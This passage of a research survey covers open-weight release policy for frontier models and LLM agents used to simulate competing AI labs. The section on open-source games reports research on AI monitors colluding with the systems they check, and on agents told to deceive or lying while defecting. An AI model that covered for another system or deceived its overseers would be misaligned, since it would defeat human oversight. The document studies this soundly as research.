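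Measuring marginal risk requires a baseline, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that a shared one is often hard to establish. The choice of baseline greatly changes the result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that the Chinese lab Moonshot announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor, Kimi K3, and 86 per cent for DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash. The new model is a large addition to what attackers can download if the baseline is Kimi K3, but it adds nothing on this test if the baseline is DeepSeek's model.

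The right baseline also varies by actor. An intelligence agency may be able to steal a closed model's weights, while a volunteer who maintains free software cannot.

### Three groups and four release policies

Daniel Commey's model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore treats three groups separately. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to pursue substitutes. Opportunistic attackers do not, and they misuse a model mainly when it is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and individuals who keep software secure. A lab that has finished a model chooses among four policies:

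- *Controlled access*: the lab keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- *Defender-first window*: chosen defenders get the model first, and the public gets the weights later.
- *Safeguarded open weights*: everyone gets the weights immediately, with safeguards built in.
- *Minimally restricted open weights*: everyone gets the weights immediately, with few safeguards.

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute. The wait follows the same exponential distribution that Heesen used for scientific discoveries, so a group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average. The baseline values of λ, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The rates of independent routes to a substitute add, so an attacker with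 a rate of 0.25 for theft and 0.70 for a rival's release has a total rate of 0.95.

Defenders sometimes need an alternative to the closed models they can already pay to use. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The company tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to assume that controlled access serves every defender.

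### Whom withholding delays

To compare the two groups, Commey adds up how long each has the capability, giving later years less weight at a discount rate ρ. Someone who has it from the start gets a total of 1/ρ. Someone who finds a substitute after *T* years gets e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ. Averaging over the exponential waiting time gives

average access = (1/ρ) × λ / (λ + ρ)

This expression rises with λ. Under controlled access, attackers therefore have more access than defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Immediate release gives both groups 1/ρ, so neither has an advantage.

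With the baseline rates and ρ at 0.35, withholding leaves attackers with 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders with 1.90, compared with 2.86 for each after a release. Withholding reduces defenders' access more than attackers', but attackers still lose more than a quarter of theirs. If attackers can do much more harm with a year of access than defenders can prevent with one, withholding can be the better policy even though it leaves defenders with less access than attackers.

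In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives how quickly attackers must find substitutes before release becomes better than controlled access:

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

Here θ is how much better controlled access would be than release if attackers could never find a substitute, divided by all the harm that sophisticated attackers could do if they had the model from the start. If θ is 0.5, λ* is 0.35, so controlled access is better only if attackers would need more than 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, that threshold falls to about nine months. If θ is 1 or more, perhaps because opportunistic misuse is severe, release is never better, however quickly sophisticated attackers could find a substitute.

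### How much a release adds

A government may care less about total access than about what each group can do by a certain date. Immediate release gives a group the model for certain, so the expected gain after *t* years is

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Two of Commey's cases, both for a period of one year, give opposite rankings of speed but the same ranking of gains:

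| | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Usefulness to attackers | Usefulness to defenders | Gain to attackers | Gain to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defenders find substitutes faster** | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| **Attackers find substitutes faster** | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the first case, a release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders after a year, because most defenders would have found a substitute by then anyway. After three months the ratio is only 1.4, because few members of either group would have found a substitute by then. In the second case, attackers are likely to have a substitute already, but the model is so much more useful to them that they still gain slightly more than defenders.

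Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes for a released model, so a release gives them nearly all of its usefulness whenever it happens, provided they can run it. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore expects misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Small defenders face the same obstacle. Some attackers and defenders could instead use a commercial hosting service or a smaller model derived from the original, so a simulation should record separately who can download a model and who can use it.

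### A head start for defenders

A defender-first window protects people only if defenders put the model to use before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years. The chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders finish before attackers, and the second is the chance that one of them finishes before the window closes.

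| Length of window | Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average time to a substitute | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 3 months | 11% |
| Unlimited | 2 years | 3 months | 11% |
| 1 year | 3 months | 3 months | 50% |
| 1 year | 5 months | 13 months | 70% |

The first row is one of Commey's worked cases (μ = 0.5, λ = 4), and the last row uses the baseline rates. Extending the window barely helps in the first case, because attackers nearly always find a substitute before the year ends. Helping defenders deploy faster would achieve far more.

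Very short delays help defenders little, even in good conditions. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese lab Z.ai planned to delay publishing the model's weights until about two weeks after launch because of the cybersecurity risk. Customers could use the model through Z.ai's service in the meantime, so defenders did not get access first. Even if only defenders had had access, two weeks would give them about a 9 per cent chance of success at the baseline rates.

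Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model the same kind of window in more detail. A lab decides how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers do. The two sides then compete over one or more software flaws. In each week each side attempts one step, which succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model it has:

1. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually over nine weeks.
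2. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from the patch to the flaw.

Landolt and colleagues solve this contest by backward induction. They work out both sides' best choices in the final week, use the results to find the best choices in the week before, and continue back to the start. The lab then picks the window with the best result for defenders, after subtracting a penalty for each week of delay.

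Their estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and its more capable successor Claude Mythos Preview show why timing matters. For a single flaw, ignoring attacks that work backwards from a patch, the average times are:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody (both sides have Opus 4.6)** | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| **Both sides** | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| **Defenders only** | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

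If attackers and defenders both get the better model, both speed up, but the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to about 3. If only defenders get it, they move ahead. In the full game, defenders are hardly better off when everyone has Mythos Preview than when everyone has the much weaker GPT-4o, and attacks are more frequent with Mythos Preview.

For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window is 24 weeks if there are two flaws and 12 weeks if there is one. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

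The evidence supports having a defender-first window more strongly than it supports any particular length. Landolt and colleagues had no data on how much a lab loses from delay, and picked a value from the range in which a window of intermediate length is best. The probabilities of success at each step were estimated from benchmark results by a panel of five simulated experts, all run on the language model GPT-5.1. When Landolt and colleagues varied these estimates within the panel's disagreement, a defender-first window remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of draws, depending on the pair of models.

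A more serious limitation is that attackers in the game never find a substitute during the window. At Commey's baseline rate, they would have a 35 per cent chance of finding one within 24 weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on offensive cyber tasks. A 24-week window lasts five and a half months, so a comparable open-weight model could well appear before it ends.

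### Releases cannot be undone

Tse and colleagues point out that a lab can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release. If the lab stops offering the weights, people who already have copies can still keep them and pass them on.

This makes waiting valuable even when an immediate release looks worthwhile. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth 10 if it is harmless, but has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous use, which would cause a loss of 60. Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average. Suppose a year of testing would reveal any danger, but the delay would reduce the benefits from 10 to 8. Waiting, and then releasing the model only if it is harmless, is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average. With a hosted model, the lab could avoid some of this delay by launching immediately and withdrawing the model if a danger appeared.

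Commey represents irreversibility more simply, as a one-time loss of 0.38 for safeguarded open weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted ones in the baseline case. The lab commits to a policy at the start and learns nothing afterwards, so Commey's model leaves out the value of waiting for information. A simulation could include this value by letting labs test an AI model for several rounds before committing to a policy.

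Attackers can also remove safeguards from downloaded weights. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers always do, but that safeguards still deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13 per cent less effective for defenders. Safeguards are worth having if they prevent more harm than they cause by hindering defenders. The real figures may be much less favourable. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks in tests by British and American government evaluators.

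### Which policy comes out best

The full model combines these effects with the other benefits of access, such as privacy and competition, and the harm from delay. It ranks policies by their value to society, so a lab with commercial reasons to open or close an AI model might choose differently. The first column below gives the baseline result. The second uses the same formulas without the assumption that a larger and more varied community of defenders gives extra protection by covering software that others miss.

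| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Welfare without extra protection from wider participation |
|---|---|---|
| **Controlled access** | −1.46 | −1.55 |
| **Defender-first window** | −1.07 | −1.54 |
| **Safeguarded open weights** | −1.11 | −1.84 |
| **Minimally restricted open weights** | −1.96 | −2.69 |

At baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years narrowly beats an immediate safeguarded release. Without the extra protection from many independent defenders, safeguarded release falls well behind controlled access. The case for open weights here therefore depends heavily on the argument, made by the signatories of the July open letter, that many such defenders will find more flaws. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

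Because the inputs are so uncertain, Commey varied 13 of them at once and recalculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of values spread evenly over their ranges. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. Many of the wins were narrow, including 118 of the defender-first window's 642 wins, in which it led by less than 0.01.

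These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is best. They would be only if every combination of inputs were equally likely, and Commey chose the ranges to illustrate competing mechanisms, without data on how likely any value is. Controlled access shows how strongly the choice of range affects the result:

| Input | Controlled access best, lowest quarter of the range | Controlled access best, highest quarter |
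|---|---|---|
| **Opportunistic misuse** | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| **Other benefits of wider access** | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| **Speed at which attackers find substitutes, relative to defenders** | 25.3% | 12.9% |

An analyst's view of controlled access would depend on which levels of opportunistic misuse they thought realistic, because it was hardly ever best at low levels but was best more than a third of the time at high levels. When Commey narrowed all the ranges, the share of cases in which controlled access was best fell to 7.7 per cent. When he widened them, it rose to 32.3 per cent, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent.

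The comparison between inputs is more informative than the totals. Within these ranges, how quickly attackers find substitutes matters less than the amount of opportunistic misuse or the other benefits of access. Resolving the dispute about whether foreign rivals will soon catch up may therefore not determine which policy to choose.

### Removing a capability before release

Moonshot tried a different kind of protection with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during training, although nobody was training it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security-related material in the training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

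It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each model had three attempts at each task, which was to turn a known flaw in software such as the Linux kernel into a working attack. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 per cent. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model still usually succeeded.

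In Commey's terms, the cuts reduce the usefulness *q* of the model, whereas an ordinary safeguard only discourages people from using an ability the model still has. Removing a refusal does not restore the missing ability, though an attacker with suitable data might be able to train it back in. The cuts also affect defenders, who need to find the same flaws to fix them. Moonshot's comparison measures only attacks, so it does not show how much protection was lost.

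Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's own test, reducing the model's hacking ability moved it from ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to slightly behind it. Moonshot also pointed to more capable closed models that had been public for at least three months. But closed models are an imperfect baseline, because their providers can watch for misuse and cut off attackers' accounts.

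In December, AISI published an independent test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), using three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack). K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Neither model completed the hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed about the same. The cuts may have kept K3.1 Pro from narrowing that gap, but they did not make the public wait longer than usual for the abilities of a June frontier model.

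A simulated lab could follow Moonshot's principle by releasing a model only if more capable ones had been public for some time. If every open-weight lab compared its models with closed models, the open frontier would follow the closed frontier at a fixed distance. If each lab compared its models only with other open-weight models, none could advance the open frontier.

### Attackers and defenders who respond to each other

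Both papers solve or compute their results directly, without simulating a population of agents. In Commey's model, attackers and defenders each decide how hard to look for substitutes without considering what the other does. Landolt and colleagues let the two sides respond to each other's progress from week to week, but there is only one lab, and each side's speed depends only on which model it has.

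Announcing a window may change how hard attackers try. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for flaws. Making the bank more liable for breaches leads it to repair more flaws, but the attacker expects this and hurries to strike first. The extra spending on defence can then exceed the harm it prevents.

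Under Commey's formula, a one-year window succeeds 70 per cent of the time at the baseline rates. If the announcement makes attackers search twice as fast, the figure falls to 56 per cent. If defenders also deploy twice as fast in response, it rises to 72 per cent.

A simulation could also let the lab choose how many defenders to include. More recipients protect more software, but the model might leak from any of them, a risk that Commey leaves out. Suppose each recipient adds 0.01 to the rate at which attackers obtain the model. With 50 recipients, the chance that a representative defender deploys in time falls from 70 to 62 per cent. The wider group may still be better, because many more organisations have that chance.

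Other labs make the largest difference, because one lab's released model can substitute for another's. Suppose two labs have equally capable models, and releasing a model adds 1 to a lab's payoff. The first release also causes harm that lowers each lab's payoff by 3, while a second adds no further harm because attackers already have what they need. If lab B releases its model, lab A gets −2 by releasing and −3 by withholding, so it releases too. If B withholds, A gets −2 by releasing and 0 by withholding, so it withholds. Both releasing and both withholding are therefore equilibria, although both labs are better off if neither releases. Once one lab has released, the other can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk. If each lab expects the other to release, they could therefore cause harm that neither would have caused had it expected the other to withhold.

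## Language models as the simulated labs and governments

The simulated companies and researchers in the models so far follow rules written in advance, such as copying whichever rival earned more. Researchers have begun to replace such rules with a large language model (LLM), which reads a description of the situation and decides what to do. An LLM agent can negotiate in words, interpret a licence or react to an event that nobody planned for. But the modeller has no formula to inspect and can learn how the agent behaves only by running it many times.

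### From a fixed rule to a prompt

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code that writes the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of the state. In a simulated race between labs, one round might go like this:

1. The harness sends each lab's model a prompt with the rules, the lab's current position, what it knows about its rivals, and the actions it may take.
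2. The labs exchange messages, if the rules allow it.
3. Each model replies with an action in a fixed format. The harness checks that the action is allowed and keeps it secret until every lab has chosen.
4. The harness calculates the new positions, earnings and accidents, and writes them into the next prompts.

A language model retains nothing between prompts, so the harness has to supply the agent's history each time, either in full or as a summary. A summary can change what the agent does. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four agents play several short games before a ten-round game about contributing to a common pot. After each short game, another model wrote a strategic lesson for the agents' next prompts. Agents earned an average of 154 tokens in the final game with these lessons, and 251 when bland advice such as "Consider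 your options carefully" replaced them. Most of the short games rewarded betrayal, and the lessons led agents to expect it in the longer game too. A simulated lab could become distrustful in the same way, because of how the harness summarised its history.

### Language models in the race experiment

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave seven language models the same two-player AI race that people had played, which allows a direct comparison. The team included the two researchers who had run the human version. Unsafe moves were faster but raised the winner's risk of losing everything, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Each model played 30 races, running both companies in each.

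Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5, 54 for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 for three Gemini models. The next table gives the rates over whole races for five of the models, each based on ten races. Its first row gives the prediction of the evolutionary model that the human study used.

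| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary theory** | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of these models follows the theory, which predicts almost constant unsafe play at a risk of 60 per cent and a sharp drop between 60 and 90. The two OpenAI models hardly react to the risk, and the Gemini models react gradually. Claude Opus 5 switches abruptly. Nearly all its moves were unsafe at 10 per cent and almost none were at 90, and its overall unsafe rate of 33 per cent implies that it was also safe at 60.

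The payoffs may explain Opus's choices. In a race of average length, two companies that are always safe have an expected payoff of 59 each. Two that are always unsafe have an expected payoff of 61 each at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. Opus therefore behaved as if it were choosing for both companies at once, which works well when the rival is a copy of itself. Whatever Opus's reason, a simulation in which one model plays every lab could make restraint look easier than it would be among real competitors.

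GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but different facts predicted its decisions. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each group's decisions to see which facts best predicted the next move. The opponent's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. It was also the strongest predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, at 51 per cent, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at 34 per cent. These figures show what helps to predict a move, which need not be what causes it.

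The paper's title refers to variety. The researchers sorted 760 players' opening rounds by similarity and found 11 common patterns. People appeared in all 11, whereas every Opus player fell into two and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano players into three. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets 340 different people against one model answering the same prompt repeatedly, and one person playing 60 times might be predictable too. But many simulations also use one model for every agent.

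Giving each agent a personality adds variety, but a modeller who labels one lab cautious and another bold comes close to choosing the result. In seven language models tested this way, changing a line in the prompt from the most cautious description of the company's executive to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, willingness to take risks had not predicted unsafe play.

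Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies. Han's earlier work suggests that more competitors make unsafe conduct more attractive, but GPT-5-nano's unsafe rate was 16 per cent with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of companies, so these races cannot isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

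A modeller could easily misread the effect of falling behind. Without a personality in the prompt, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices in 33 per cent of its moves when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. With a daring personality, it was unsafe more often when leading. The likely explanation is that unsafe moves are faster, so companies that make many of them end up in the lead, whether or not leading makes them reckless.

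### A prototype with four labs and two states

An open-source prototype from 2026 comes closer to simulating the whole AI industry. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model each play the company that made it, under the jurisdiction of the United States or China. Each company has computing power, money and influence, and four scores from 0 to 100 for its values: how far ahead it looks, how transparent it is, how much risk it tolerates and how democratic it is. In each turn, which represents a year, the companies can send each other a few hundred words and then each take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, investing, lobbying their government or reducing a competitor's influence.

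The two states have resources that grow automatically and values that a jury of three language models adjusts once a year, so they are not players in the same sense as the companies. A second jury checks the companies' proposed actions against the rules, and a third scores how well the world is doing and how responsibly each company behaved.

Very little of this concerns openness directly. A company can become more transparent or publish a "narrative" that shifts its own or another company's values by up to five points. But none of the seven actions lets a company release a model or a result, so rivals gain nothing to build on. Transparency here is closer to Bostrom's openness about plans than to open weights. A modeller could add a release action that raises every other company's capability, which would bring the spillovers of the race game into the simulation.

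The developers ran the simulation dozens of times, with three turns per run. Transparency increased after an imagined breakthrough in AI alignment, and hoarding increased after a partial nationalisation of computing power. The state of the world scored higher in runs where companies used the message channel. The developers do not claim statistical conclusions and note that three turns are too few to show where a race would settle.

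Two features of the design favour cooperation. Companies always tell the truth about their actions, which rules out false capability reports. Part of each company's score is also the jury's opinion of its conduct, so a company gains from restraint even if no competitor responds to it. When the developers gave the jury's opinion more weight, the companies competed less for computing power.

### When agents can talk

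Madmoun and Lahlou's best-known result partly inspired the prototype's message channel. Their agents played a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the hare hunters get 3 each and the stag hunters get nothing. Letting each agent broadcast one non-binding word before choosing raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 per cent.

The four players were Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Without communication, they never hunted the stag. This is understandable, because an agent needs to be at least 67 per cent sure that each of the other three will cooperate before the stag is worth the risk (0.67³ × 10 is about 3). In groups of two pairs, with each pair from the same model family, cooperation was 52 per cent without communication and 100 per cent with it.

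Talk works well in the stag hunt because nobody has a reason to lie. An agent that says it will hunt the stag wants the others to believe it, and wants to keep its word if they do the same. But in the two-lab publishing game, a lab that persuades its rival to publish does best by withholding its own work. The stag hunt is therefore a good model of labs that would all adopt a standard if they were sure the others would, but it fits poorly when labs can gain from a rival's openness while staying closed.

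In Madmoun and Lahlou's common-pot game, talking raised agents' contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered their average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens, because agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Each of the four players receives 20 tokens per round. The game multiplies contributions by 1.6 and splits the result equally, so each token contributed returns only 0.4 to its contributor. Players can also pay to punish one another. If all four had contributed nothing and punished nobody for ten rounds, each would have earned 200 tokens. When the multiplier was 4, talking raised contributions to 100 per cent, but each token then returned a full token to its contributor, so agents had nothing to gain by holding back.

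Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the stag hunt experiment, although Madmoun and Lahlou report the same pattern with GPT-4o and o1-preview. The closest later evidence comes from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), which varied how groups of agents could communicate. Average cooperation was 59 per cent with no messages, 70 per cent with private messages alone, and 92 per cent with public messages, with or without private ones. Gemini cooperated less with private messages than with none (31.5 compared with 55.5 per cent), because private messages allowed side deals and unenforceable promises. Qwen reached only 62 per cent even with full communication, and sometimes lied while defecting.

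The reason talk helps is less clear. Madmoun and Lahlou's prompt told agents that the message should help them coordinate, so the instruction may account for part of the benefit. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates several possible causes, including what a message says, the presence of extra text, and who supposedly sent it. Training may also matter. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) points to a tension between a model's training as a helpful assistant and its role as a competitor, which makes the model especially sensitive to other players' messages.

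Evidence from people and from simpler simulations makes the basic effect more believable. Conversation reliably raises cooperation among people in such dilemmas, according to research reviewed in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026). In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), which simulates agents that follow simple rules and use no language model, non-binding signals helped sustain cooperation on a network even when agents sometimes acted at random. If a study of labs needs only signals, these simpler agents may be enough.

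### When agents write the rules

Labs and governments can also agree on rules, and language models can write those rules in a simulation. GovSim is a simulation in which LLM agents share a fishery that collapses if they catch too much. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents can also propose laws as short computer programs. A checker tests each law on a copy of the fishery, the agents vote, and the simulation enforces any law that passes.

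After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity, and each agent needs 7 units per round to survive. Rehm ran eight models five times each under three conditions. A run counted as a success if the group lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved.

| Lake | Catch it can sustain | Catch five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
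| **Abundant** | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| **Shrinking** | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| **Too small for everyone** | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there was enough for everyone, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They did almost nothing under scarcity. The agents could have saved most of the group by expelling a member early, and they often drafted laws to do so. But when the preview of a law named the member it would remove, the law passed only 1.6 per cent of the time. Starting with a shared reserve of 100 units raised success on the smallest lake to 27.5 per cent, mostly by letting the agents support everyone.

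Rehm then held repeated votes on a single expulsion law, changing only how it worked and what voters saw. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when it took effect immediately and the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent of the time when it would remove the victim only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate the difference, even though most of them described the removal in their own words.

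AI labs could face a similar vote on a rule against releasing models above some level of capability. Simulated labs might accept the rule while no model is near the limit and reject it once the proposal names a lab whose product it would block. People may well vote this way too, but a modeller would have to repeat the vote with different wording before concluding anything about the rule itself.

### When agents can read each other's code

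Players can say one thing and do another. A different line of research removes that possibility by having each player submit a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing. Game theorists call these open-source games. "Open-source" here refers to the players' decision rules, so it is closer to openness about plans and governance than to releasing an AI model.

In the two-lab publishing game, publication can become an equilibrium when each lab's program can read the other's code. Suppose both labs submit a program that publishes only if the other program is identical to itself. Both publish and get 2. If one lab changes its program in order to withhold, the programs no longer match, so the other lab's program withholds too. The lab that made the change gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have earned by withholding alone, so neither lab gains by changing its program. This equilibrium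 is fragile, because a harmless difference in the code would also end cooperation.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play such games. They first asked models to read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when names that hinted at a program's strategy were removed, and 84 per cent when nearly every name in the code was scrambled.

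Agents running on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs for two games, rewriting them after each of ten rounds. Some agents were told to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception wherever it helped. The deceptive agents earned little more than their opponents. Most programs read the opponent's code heavily in the first round and relied more on the opponent's past behaviour after that, so visible code mattered mainly before the players had any history.

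To see which type would last, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured each type's average earnings against every other type and put these into an equation in which more successful types become more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents is stable, but so is a population of deceptive ones. In the other game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers always take over. Visible code makes cooperation possible in these games but does not guarantee it. The calculation assumes that the types' earnings stay fixed as the population changes, and it uses results from only one language model and two-player games.

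Cooperation between agents is sometimes unwelcome. If one AI system is supposed to check another's work, for example, the two may do better by covering for each other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) treat such collusion as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma and study how much the agents must know about each other to sustain it. Their players are eight hand-written programs, not language models. One of them cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program do cooperate, although each copy's choice seems to depend on the other's, and a computer has checked the proof of this result.

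Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency from 0, where a program has no information about its opponent, to 1, where it can identify its opponent exactly. They also varied caution, the level of confidence required for a program to cooperate. When caution is 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appears, and every simulated population reaches it. When caution is 0.5, the threshold is 0.14. The single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, but high transparency also leads to full cooperation under the opposite assumption.

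AI labs could use the same mechanism to promise to slow down together or to agree to hide accidents from a regulator. The mechanism also requires a commitment that real organisations rarely have. A submitted program will run as written, but a lab that publishes its plans can change them the next day. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and constitutions as programs in this sense. These bind an organisation to some extent, but they leave much more to interpretation than code does.

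### What the results can support

An agent may make a sensible-looking move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. They did not give this test to the seven models in their main comparison, which are newer and may do much better.

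The same small model responded to details that should not matter. It never made an unsafe move at any level of risk when the race was presented as a story about technology, but it made unsafe moves up to a third of the time under other stories with identical rules. The story affected play in six comparisons when the letter P stood for the safe move, but in none when Q did. Larger models are also sensitive to wording. In Rehm's experiments, adding one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent.

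Language models' training data also includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma and its famous strategies, so an agent may be reproducing a textbook answer. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner scrambled the names in programs, but this is only a partial check, because a well-known strategy keeps its logic under any name. Cooperative agents remained competitive in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the less familiar coin game, which may reflect memorisation, though the coin game is also harder to program. The problem is probably worse when a model plays a real company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, because it was trained on years of commentary about how that company behaves and may imitate its reputation.

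Results are even harder to interpret when language models do the scoring. In the four-company prototype, the juries consist of Claude, GPT and Gemini, so every company except DeepSeek has a related model on the juries. A high score for the state of the world means that these models rated what they read favourably. Code could instead measure outcomes such as how many models the companies released, how far ahead the leader was, and how many accidents occurred.

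Defenders of the method accept much of this. Anthis and colleagues (2025), whose position paper Pham and colleagues cite, call LLM simulations a promising research method, mainly for pilot studies and exploration until researchers have checked them against the relevant people. Another study that Pham and colleagues cite offers some support. Its simulated participants reproduced the general findings of three out of four classic experiments with people, but were unrealistically accurate in the fourth. Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, add that simulated agents allow experiments at a scale, and on questions, that would be impractical or unethical with human participants. For example, it would be impractical to have the heads of four AI companies repeat the same race a thousand times.

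Human experiments and fixed-rule models have weaknesses too. The people in the race experiment were online volunteers playing for £2, and nobody has shown that labs copy each other according to the Fermi rule. A result that appears with people, fixed rules and several language models would be more convincing than one that appears with only one of them. LLM agents provide stronger evidence when the question is how AI systems themselves will behave, as in the work on collusion, because the experiment then observes the agents it is meant to study.

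## Building a complete simulation and testing it

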